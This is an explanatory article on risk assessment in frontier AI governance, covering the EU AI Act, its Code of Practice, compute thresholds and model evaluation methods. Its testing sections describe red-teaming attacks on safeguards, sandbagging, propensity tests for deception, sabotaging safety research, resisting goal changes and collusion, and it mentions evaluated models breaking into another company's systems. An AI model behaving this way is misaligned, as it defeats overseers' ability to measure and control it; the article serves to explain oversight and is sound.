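# Risk assessment as the first step in governing frontier AI: what it requires and where it has been adopted

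## What putting risk assessment first means

Evaluation-led governance is a way of regulating artificial intelligence in which developers must assess how dangerous a model is before deciding what safeguards it needs and whether to release it. A model that adds little danger can be released with light safeguards, but one that could help a novice make a biological weapon needs strong safeguards first. If no safeguard is good enough, the developer must withhold the model. The approach mainly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train these models on huge amounts of data instead of programming their abilities one by one, so even the developer has to test a model to learn what it can do.

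The European Union has put the approach into law through its AI Act, and several large AI companies follow versions of it under their own policies. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes a general move from statements of principle toward rules, evaluations and commitments. It also lists technical safety and evaluation among the weaker areas of governance so far. Much of the argument about the approach is over the fact that governments are basing more decisions on tests that are still immature.

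### Hazard, capability, evaluation and risk

Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), which usually works on food and consumer products, uses a tiger to explain the difference between hazard and risk in *Why a tiger is a hazard, but not necessarily a risk*. The tiger is a hazard because it can injure people badly. The risk is low while it is in a zoo enclosure, but far higher if someone meets the same tiger in the wild.

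In the tiger example, how high the tiger can jump is a capability. Measuring the jump corresponds to a model evaluation, which is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. To decide whether to open, the zoo also needs a risk assessment, which combines the height of the jump with the height of the fence, the number of visitors, the chance that a keeper leaves a gate open and the injuries that would follow, and ends in a judgement about whether the danger is acceptable. A keeper who measures the jump just after feeding time may get a number that is too low, and AI testers can similarly underestimate what a model can do.

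Risk depends on how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. The AI Act's legal definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, also combines probability and severity. A very unlikely event can still be a large risk if it would kill thousands of people.

Businesses often define risk more broadly than safety standards do. *Risk management* (2018), a general standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes good surprises as well as bad ones. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) give priority to a narrower definition from a safety standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers only the probability and severity of harm. A company that measures risk against its own objectives could count a late product launch as a risk alongside a cyberattack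 on a hospital, while the safety definition excludes the late launch.

### From reactors and aircraft to AI models

Much of the method comes from industries where accidents kill people, such as nuclear power and aviation. Engineers there use probabilistic risk assessment, which *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends as a model for AI. It combines two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from a mishap, such as a burst pipe, and branches into what could happen next. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backwards to the failures that could cause it. By assigning a probability to each step, engineers can estimate how often the disaster is likely to occur.

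Regulators then set the limit. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which Campos and colleagues convert to one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single plane. Behrens and Özcan write in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that operators of American nuclear plants must show that core damage would occur less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large radioactive release less than once in a million. Such rules often arrived late. The United States, for example, introduced safety procedures for federally owned dams in 1978, after several major failures, including the Teton Dam's in 1976.

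AI companies began writing comparable policies before any law required them to, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published one by 2024. These documents, now usually called safety frameworks, explain how a company assesses and handles severe risks. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) sets out voluntary pledges that the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Thirteen more developers, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, agreed to publish frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 nations also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI.

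There was already some reason to doubt such promises. Four major developers had agreed at the earlier Bletchley summit to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cited a Politico report from April 2024 that three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute the promised access. Campos and colleagues also found that the early frameworks generally ignored the existing literature on risk management and lacked a well-defined limit on acceptable risk.

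The AI Act turned part of this voluntary practice into a legal duty. The Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and has been in force since 1 August 2024. Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, describes it as essentially product safety legislation, with stricter requirements for higher risks. Much of the Act covers AI systems, which are products that combine one or more models with an interface and a use. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models. Its heaviest duties fall on providers, the companies that develop a model or system and put it on the market, when their models carry systemic risk. Systemic risk is specific to the most capable models and could cause large-scale harm in the Union. The law presumes that a model carries this risk once its training passes a set amount of computation. The Future of Life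 Institute's *Article 55* lists the duties, which are to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. They have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

Article 55 is only a few lines long, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies the working detail. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). It is voluntary, and providers may show by other means that they comply with the Act. Only its Safety and Security chapter concerns systemic risk; the other two cover transparency and copyright. Signatories of that chapter write a Safety and Security Framework, apply it to each model, and send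 a Model Report on the risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Their central promise, in Measure 4.2 of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Each company makes that determination itself, using criteria it has written and must justify.

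### The risk management cycle

Industries use different terms but follow roughly the same sequence. In ISO's version, an organisation first sets criteria for how much risk it will accept and of what kind. It then identifies the risks, analyses how likely and how serious each one is, and judges the results against the criteria. ISO calls this last step "evaluation", whereas AI developers use that word for tests that feed the analysis. If the risk is too high, the organisation treats it by removing the source, lowering the likelihood, reducing the consequences or dropping the activity. Then it monitors the result and repeats the process. "Risk assessment" covers the identifying, analysing and judging, and the Code uses the term in the same way.

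Suppose a provider suspects that its new model could help criminals break into the computers of a power grid. Under the Code, it writes out scenarios of how the attack might unfold. It collects information that does not depend on the model, such as records of past incidents, and tests the model on relevant tasks. It uses this evidence to estimate the probability and severity of harm, then compares the result with its acceptance criteria, leaving a safety margin for error. If the risk is too high, the provider adds safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers or access for vetted users only. It then returns to the first step and identifies the risks again, because safeguards sometimes fail and, as ISO points out, treating a risk can create new ones.

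Risk assessment therefore comes first in each round, and signatories must complete a full round before they place a model on the market. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), another full round is needed if the reasons for judging the risk acceptable no longer hold, or if the way people use the model or build it into products changes substantially. Between full rounds, providers run lighter tests at trigger points they chose in advance, and keep monitoring the model after release. The Act takes the same approach to AI systems in sensitive fields such as hiring, for which the European Commission's *Article 9* calls risk management a "continuous iterative process".

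A single assessment would quickly become outdated, because after release users connect a model to new tools and find ways around its safeguards. Publishing a method for defeating a model's refusals, for example, weakens its safeguards without changing its capabilities.

A company has to set its risk limit before the assessment, because if it waits for the test results, it can pick a limit that the model happens to meet. Campos and colleagues argue that developers can also do most of the remaining preparation before the final training run, including modeling the risks, setting the tolerance and predicting which safeguards they will need. That leaves only the measurements and open-ended probing for unexpected risks for the period when the company is impatient to launch.

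### Other places to start

Liability is a weaker starting point than risk assessment for the harms that most worry regulators of frontier AI, which Behrens and Özcan describe as large, irreversible, hard to predict and able to cross borders. A legislature that began with liability would wait for harm and then make whoever caused it pay. This requires no forecasting, and the prospect of a large bill gives developers their own reason to take care. But damages for a catastrophe could exceed everything the developer owns, and compensation can't reverse a harm such as an epidemic. Liability can still work alongside assessment, since a developer that expects to pay for harm has more reason to test honestly.

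Under licensing, the state decides whether a company may go ahead. No company may build, run or dismantle a nuclear plant, for example, without a licence. The national regulator defines acceptable risk, and the operator has to prove that its plant meets the standard. In Britain the proof is a safety case, a document that sets out the hazards and shows that the operator has reduced the risks as far as is reasonable. Licensing therefore includes a risk assessment, but unlike a nuclear operator, a signatory of the European Code for frontier models reports its reasoning to the AI Office without having to wait for a permit. Licensing gives the public more control over the decision. It also needs an authority with enough expert staff to judge every application, and it makes harmless products wait for approval along with dangerous ones.

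With a ban, lawmakers make the judgement once, for everybody. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The newest prohibition, which takes effect in December 2026, covers systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Bans suit practices that a statute can name, but they fit general-purpose models badly because the same skill may help both a vaccine researcher and someone who wants to spread a disease. Lawmakers could ban any model above a certain level of ability, but somebody would still have to assess each model's ability first.

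The last alternative is to regulate particular uses. The Act treats software that sorts job applications, marks exams or scores credit as high-risk, and imposes duties on those uses regardless of the underlying model. This works when the provider knows what its product is for, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose, and someone planning an attack will not declare that use. Ziosi and colleagues add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

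The AI Act combines bans, rules on how AI is used, and assessment of the most capable models. Assessment matters most where lawmakers cannot predict what a product will do.

### Matching safeguards to danger, and the trouble with measurement

The best reason to start with assessment is that it lets developers match safeguards to the danger. Campos and colleagues relate three quantities, any two of which determine the third: the risk a developer will tolerate, the measured level of danger, and the strength of the safeguards. Once a developer knows how dangerous a model is and how much risk it will accept, it can work out how strong the safeguards must be. A uniform rule would burden harmless models and under-protect the public from dangerous ones. It could also remove useful abilities. The Code encourages targeted methods that reduce the risk of biological weapons without needlessly weakening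 a model's help with medicine.

All of this depends on measuring the jump, which is the weakest part of the approach. Frontier models change faster than aircraft and reactors, which have long operating records. Ziosi and colleagues report that this rapid change has led to a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus". ISO warns that even in ordinary risk management, highly uncertain events are difficult to quantify, which is a particular problem when the consequences are severe.

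Tests are also more likely to underestimate a model's dangerous capabilities than to overestimate them. A model that completes a dangerous task in a test can do the task, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. An underestimate then leads to weaker safeguards and an earlier release, with a formal document used to justify both.

The Code addresses this objection by requiring the safety margin to allow for tests that miss some of a model's ability, and one of its opening recitals invokes the precautionary principle where the data do not permit a complete assessment. But to choose a margin, a provider must estimate how wrong its tests could be, with little history to go on. A thin margin would not answer the objection, while a very wide one would keep many models off the market whatever the tests found, which comes close to a ban.

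Starting with a different policy would not easily avoid the problem of weak measurement. A licensing authority would be relying on the same tests. Liability avoids them only by waiting for harm to occur, and a ban avoids them only by giving up the benefits along with the danger. Weak measurement is a better reason to limit what a reassuring result can authorise than to skip the assessment.

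## Which models, moments and risks an assessment must cover

The EU's AI Act uses the amount of computation in a model's training to decide which developers must normally assess systemic risk. If training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (simple calculations), the Act presumes that the model is among the most capable and carries systemic risk. A developer can estimate this total before training begins, when there is no model yet to test.

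### How a model comes under the EU rules

The European Commission's *Article 51* page sets out the EU AI Act's test for systemic risk. A model meets the test if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Benchmarks and other technical tools can establish this, but the Act presumes it if training the model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that supports enforcement of the Act.

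Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider before designating a model. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* begins with the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts as it learns), the size and quality of the training data, and the computation used. The annex also covers the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. The Commission could therefore designate a fairly small model that is unusually autonomous.

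As Article 51 is worded, a very capable model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations could qualify as posing systemic risk without any designation. However, the European Commission says in its FAQ that it does not expect providers of such models to notify it or follow the safety duties unless it has designated the models.

Under Article 52, a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once a model passes the threshold or the provider knows that it will. Companies reserve computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate whether a model will pass the threshold before they start a large pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of text and other data.

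A provider can contest the classification by showing, for instance, that its model performs far below the most advanced ones. The duties still apply while the Commission considers the argument, and they end only if it agrees. Safeguards generally don't help a provider contest the classification. A model that could help someone make a nerve agent carries systemic risk even if a filter blocks the dangerous answers. The filter counts later, when the provider judges whether the risk is acceptable.

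The provider must then meet the four duties in Article 55(1), which Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reproduces. It must evaluate the model using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and it must provide cybersecurity for both the model and its physical infrastructure.

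### Working out the number

A common rule of thumb puts training computation at 6 × parameters × training tokens. A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and another four to work out how the parameter should change. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, the sum is:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 operations

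This is almost five times the EU threshold but less than half of California's threshold of 10^26. The provider would have to meet the full set of duties in Europe, but the model would not count as a frontier model in California. Training would pass the EU threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens, roughly a fifth of the way through.

Providers may choose how to make the estimate. The Commission's guidelines offer one method based on the model's architecture, as above, and another based on the hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. If the provider used 20,000 chips, each completing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the run would take six million seconds, or about 69 days, and the hardware method would give the same total.

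The total also includes computation used for training after the first stage. If the provider uses another model to generate artificial training data, it must count the computation used to generate the data, unless the data are publicly accessible. It does not have to count the computation used to train that other model. A company could therefore train a small model on the output of a much larger one without counting the larger model's training, even though the small model benefits from it.

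Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if the change is significant. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, or 1.6 × 10^25 operations in this example. Few modifications are currently that large.

### Is computation a good trigger?

The EU threshold may already be too low for its purpose. The independent experts who led drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic risk duties. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's page, they wrote that 10^25 may have suited the handful of models it covered when the Act passed, but might soon cover many that are no longer among the most advanced. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the threshold by the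 end of 2028. One provider can make many models, so this doesn't mean hundreds of companies would be regulated.

The largest training runs already far exceed the EU threshold. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that the computation used to train notable models had grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. The highest estimate, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, or 94 times the threshold. Epoch AI, which compiles the underlying data, concludes that regulators who rely on computation thresholds must either handle a large number of models or raise the thresholds over time.

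Raising the threshold would create a different problem, because it could miss highly capable models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pre-training loss curve, which tracks how well its models predict text before any later training. He was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist for common limits on AI development. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, including some that set new performance records. Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms and considers computation an insufficient guide to what a model can do.

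A threshold of 10^26 would therefore miss some of the best models in the world. The EU threshold probably covers more of them, though Kaplan's statement doesn't show how many. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) noted that the figures included later training as well as pre-training, and that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that "most" doesn't rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more.

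Better algorithms also make any fixed compute threshold less meaningful each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 operations in August 2024 by using about 2.8 × 10^23 operations two years later. That is not far above 10^23, the Commission's rough test for whether a model counts as general-purpose.

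Whether this matters depends on what the threshold is for. If the aim is to single out the most advanced models, a model that matches the best of 2024 no longer belongs in the group. But if the 2024 model could help someone build a biological weapon, so could a cheaper model that matches it, even after better models arrive. Raising the threshold to keep pace with the frontier would exempt such models from the duties, while lowering it to cover them would also bring in a great many harmless ones.

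Computation can also be a misleading guide to ability because some kinds of training add more ability than others. Kaplan's figures show nearly identical results for the successive Claude models 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet at the end of pre-training. On Anthropic's own index of capabilities, they scored 130, 133 and 140. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good answers. The tests behind the index had different set-ups, so small gaps between scores mean little.

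Capability tests would be a more direct trigger, but a regulator would have to test every model first. A threshold based on training computation avoids this and identifies models early enough for providers to prepare. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends that regulators keep updating such thresholds and combine them with other measures. Article 51 already obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including better algorithms, but it was still 10^25 in the text in force on 27 July 2026. The Code's drafting chairs also suggested a quick procedure for contesting the presumption, and thresholds based partly on capabilities.

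The more serious gap concerns models below the computation threshold, because the Commission has to notice a dangerous one before it can designate it. Outsiders can't easily help, since about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database, including many of the newest leading ones, have no computation figure. In 2025 the drafting chairs complained that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for scanning the frontier of AI development, and called for a dedicated foresight unit. Without one, designation is a weak remedy for a threshold that developers can stay under by training models efficiently.

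### When the provider must assess

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires assessment to begin while a model is still in development. Signatories must set trigger points for lighter tests and justify their choice. A trigger point can be a date, an amount of training computation, a stage of development, or a change in who can use the model or what it can do. For example, a provider might run an automated set of hacking problems each time the training computation doubles, and again before connecting the model to the internet. These tests don't have to meet the Code's full standards for model evaluations. If the results are worrying, the provider must investigate more widely or deeply, or go straight to a full assessment.

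The provider must also confirm its Safety and Security Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. If the provider in the 69-day training run above knows on the first day that the model will cross the threshold, it has two weeks to notify the Commission and another four to confirm the Framework. The rules for judging the model would then be in place by day 42, with almost four weeks of training left. For each risk with defined tiers, the Framework must also include the provider's estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far.

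A full assessment is due before the model goes on the market. After that, Measure 7.6 of the Code requires another once the provider has reasonable grounds to doubt its case for accepting the risk. Any of these events could provide such grounds:

- The provider gives the model more training, new tools or more computing power to use when answering.
- Customers start using the model in substantially different ways.
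- A serious incident or near miss involves the model or a similar one.
- Researchers find that the original tests were unreliable, or develop much better ones.

If the provider plans to release a change that undermines its case, it must finish the new assessment before the release. For its most capable models on the market, it must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed. The provider doesn't have to repeat the parts of an earlier assessment that still hold.

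Signatories must separately review the Framework at least every 12 months to check whether its methods are still adequate and whether they have followed them. They must do this sooner if, for example, a serious incident suggests that one of their models poses unacceptable risks.

Letting the provider choose the trigger points is a weakness. Widely spaced tests cost less, but a model could gain a dangerous ability soon after one test and keep it for weeks before the next. The AI Office sees the unredacted Framework, including the reasons for the spacing, so it can at least challenge a poor choice.

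A new product name does not by itself require a new assessment. The European Commission treats every version a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model, because it considers the boundary between minor and major changes too hard to draw for now. Under the Code, a version with much greater abilities would still need a fresh assessment. But providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act, and a release that looks new may be a version of one of those models. Outsiders often can't tell whether it is, because the answer may depend on unpublished details of the training.

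### Models that stay inside the company

A model can do harm before anyone outside the company can use it. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, describes how OpenAI models under evaluation, one of them unreleased, broke into another company's systems in July 2026. Companies may also keep a model for their own research for months, or never sell it.

The EU AI Act mainly regulates products on the market. As IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains, its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development before that point from the Act's scope.

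The Code uses much broader language. Its signatories recognise that they should assess and mitigate systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before a model goes on the market. The lighter tests at trigger points would make little sense if development were not covered. The Act gives this reading some support, since Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, and Article 52 requires providers to give notice as soon as they know that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training starts.

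The two texts are reasonably compatible for a model that the provider intends to sell. The provider tests during development because it will later have to show that the risks were under control. If it skipped the early tests, the AI Office could ask why once the model was on the market. The provider therefore has a real duty to test early, but the Commission may be able to enforce it only after the dangerous period has passed.

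A model that the company never intends to sell is a harder case. According to the Commission, internal use counts as placing a model on the market at least when it is essential for providing a product or service to third parties in the Union, or when it affects the rights of people there. A model that screens a company's European job applicants would presumably qualify because it affects their rights. A model that runs unseen behind a commercial chatbot and checks every answer might also qualify. It is less clear whether using a model only to design its successor is "essential". The company could argue that the model is a research tool, while a regulator could reply that the successor could not have existed without it.

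The Commission's one-model rule may narrow the gap. It treats an unreleased version as legally the same model as one already on sale if both come from the same pre-training run, so the provider's duties should cover both. The rule does not apply this way to a model from a new run, and leaving out such a model is worse because a new run is likely to bring the largest jump in ability.

Because the Code is voluntary, it cannot extend the Act to models that the legislature excluded. If a signatory breaks the Code on a purely internal model, the Commission would still need to find a breach of the Act before it could impose a fine. On balance, the Act covers internal models that support a European product or affect people's rights in the Union, but probably not those that a company uses only for research. California's *SB 53* addresses internal use directly by requiring large developers to send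 the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of frontier models.

### Choosing which risks to assess

Commitment 2 of the Code tells signatories how to decide which risks to assess. Four are compulsory for every model with systemic risk, and Appendix 1 defines them:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm covers models that make it much easier to cause an attack or accident with such materials, or that make the consequences much worse.
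- Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence covers help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation means using a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, for example through deception or personalised persuasion.

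A provider can't drop one of these risks just because it believes its model is bad at chemistry. It still has to carry out the analysis, although the Code allows less scrutiny and shorter documents where the risk is lower.

The provider must also look for other systemic risks. It starts with five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then lists the risks of these types that the model could pose, using past incidents, experience with similar models and relevant information from the AI Office or the scientific panel. It examines the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic. The systemic ones go through the same analysis as the four compulsory risks, beginning with written scenarios of how the harm might happen.

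Whether a risk stays on the provider's list depends on the Act's definition of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the Union market, and be able to spread widely through products built on the model. A provider could remove unfair rejection of job applicants, for example, by concluding that the risk isn't specific to advanced models because far weaker software can also reject people unfairly. The risk of a government using a model to search millions of private messages for its critics would be harder to dismiss, because a more capable model could interpret more of the messages.

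Assessments are therefore less certain to cover fundamental rights than the four compulsory risks. The Act's definition includes these rights alongside public health and safety, and the Code's opening objectives include a high level of protection for them. But none of the compulsory risks is specifically about discrimination, privacy or freedom of expression. Harmful manipulation covers some threats to democracy, but for most other rights the provider decides whether to analyse the risks further. Providers have a reason to keep the list short, because each risk on it requires more testing and paperwork.

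The best defence of the Code is that it had to follow the legal definition. The drafting chairs insist that the duties concern only risks specific to frontier capabilities, and the Code states that other Union laws complement it. Discrimination in hiring depends heavily on how an employer uses a system, and the Act has separate rules for high-risk systems used in hiring. A long compulsory list could also draw scarce testers away from the risks that might kill many people.

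This defence works well for hiring if the other rules are in force, but the Commission has proposed delaying the high-risk rules for fields such as employment by up to 16 months. It works less well for mass surveillance, where the danger grows with the model's abilities and the definition would allow surveillance to be added as a fifth compulsory risk. Adding it would require revising the Code, which the chairs recommended doing at regular intervals, such as every two years. Until then, the AI Office can publish evidence about surveillance or send it to signatories, who must take it into account when they compile their lists. Providers would still decide whether to include the risk, but they would find it harder to explain leaving it out.

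## Testing a model for dangerous capabilities and behaviour

Once a provider has listed the risks, it needs to find out how much its model could contribute to each. Measure 3.2 of the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to run model evaluations for this purpose, and gives examples of suitable methods without ranking them. Most evaluations fall into five kinds, which differ greatly in cost and in how closely they resemble real harm.

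### Five kinds of test

Question benchmarks are the simplest tests. Testers give the model a fixed set of questions with known answers and can compare its percentage score with those of other models or human experts. For example, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that leading models score about 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, while experts score about 22%. Testers can easily rerun a benchmark on every new model. The score measures what the model knows, but not whether anybody could use that knowledge.

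In an agent task, the model gets a goal and a set of tools and works on its own over many steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which AISI's *Incident Report* describes as simulated networks that mimic real systems. The agent might have to find a protected piece of data, called a flag. Testers learn whether it succeeded and how far it got, and they have a transcript of everything it did. But ranges are easier than many real targets. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that AISI's ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that beats them may still fail against a well-defended company.

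Red-teaming is a form of the adversarial testing that Article 55 requires. Skilled people try to get past the model's safeguards, perhaps by disguising a forbidden request or by training the model further so that it refuses less often. They report which attacks worked and roughly how hard each was to find. Their results don't give a failure rate, because red-teamers choose the attacks they expect to succeed. If a provider's case for calling a model acceptable depends on a safeguard, such as a filter on biology questions, the Code requires the provider to test how well that safeguard holds up under attack.

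A human uplift study measures how much a model adds to what people can do without it. Researchers set two groups the same task, give only one the model, and compare the results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support. These studies come closest to measuring what a regulator wants to know about misuse, but they are the slowest kind of test.

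Tests of a model's tendencies, which the Code calls propensities, examine whether the model misbehaves without being asked to. Testers place it in a realistic situation where it could cheat, deceive or exceed its instructions, and count how often it does so. They might have it work as a coding assistant on safety research and check whether it quietly damages the work. The frequency they find may not hold in other situations. The tendencies listed in the Code include deception, lawlessness, resistance to changes in the model's goals and collusion with other models. They matter most for loss of control, which doesn't require a malicious user.

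Fixed tests find only what their designers thought to look for, so Measure 3.2 also requires open-ended testing, in which evaluators search the model for behaviour nobody predicted.

### What the Code requires of testers

Appendix 3 of the Code, whose drafting Samwald and colleagues led, sets the standard for evaluations in a full assessment. Methods must be at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. Tests must have internal validity (the result reflects the model and not a fault in the test) and external validity (the result carries over to conditions outside the test). Other researchers must also be able to reproduce the result. A provider can show this through peer review or an independent repetition, or by giving the AI Office enough data and code to check the work.

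The most demanding rules concern elicitation, testers' efforts to bring out a model's full ability. They can give the model more computing time for each answer, better tools, carefully written prompts or extra training. At a minimum, testers must match the skills of the people who might misuse the model in the provider's own risk scenarios, and the tools and software that customers are likely to connect to it. If a scenario involves an experienced criminal group with its own hacking software, testing the model in a plain chat window would not be enough. Testers must also minimise the risk of sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability.

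The evaluation team needs both technical expertise and knowledge of the risk. The Code's examples of suitable qualifications are a doctorate or equivalent research experience, having designed a recognised evaluation method, or three years' work in a relevant field. It suggests giving the team at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. As appropriate, the team should also be able to see the model's written reasoning and internal calculations. It should likewise be able to test the version with the fewest safeguards, because evaluators can learn little about a model's knowledge of pathogens if it refuses to discuss them. The company must provide enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and enough engineers to find software bugs and refusals that lower scores. Independent evaluators are entitled to similar resources.

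Most of these rules guard against scores that are too low. Appendix 3 doesn't name any benchmark or set a minimum number of runs or level of statistical confidence. This keeps the Code from going out of date with each new test, but it also means the AI Office has to argue case by case about whether a provider did enough.

### A trial in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest uplift trial so far in a physical laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on biology tasks in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The trial offered 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models'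 safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group, but nobody received laboratory protocols or advice on which materials to choose.

Three core tasks modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing virus particles. The researchers had registered completion of all three as the main outcome in advance. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

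Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are therefore consistent with AI greatly reducing a novice's chance of success, or with AI increasing it to more than two and a half times what it would otherwise be.

Other results suggested that the models gave some help. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner, and it was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps across the later tasks. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with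 a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They concluded that the models helped modestly but did not substantially increase the number of novices who could finish the work.

The trial's weakness is that so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers chose its size assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. At the success rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. According to Hong and colleagues, the respondents predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it.

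The trial could overstate or understate the danger. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would. On the other hand, they may have used the models badly. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for the model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Novices gain far more from AI on computer-based biology tasks than at the laboratory bench. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 10 people without a science background and 47 with one on written, multiple-choice and programming tasks in biology. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares uplift studies, puts their gain in accuracy at 4.16 times. A provider that relied only on computer-based studies could greatly overestimate how much its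 model helps with laboratory work.

### Why absence is harder to show

A single success shows that a model can do a task, but repeated failures only limit how high its success rate is likely to be. Suppose a model fails a hacking task 20 times in a row. If its true success rate were 14%, this would still happen about 5% of the time. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1%, testers would need to see about 300 failures in a row.

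An attacker may try more times than the testers did. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a team that stops after 20 attempts has an 82% chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one. These figures assume that both use the same prompts and tools, and no number of repeats can rule out a better prompt that nobody has tried.

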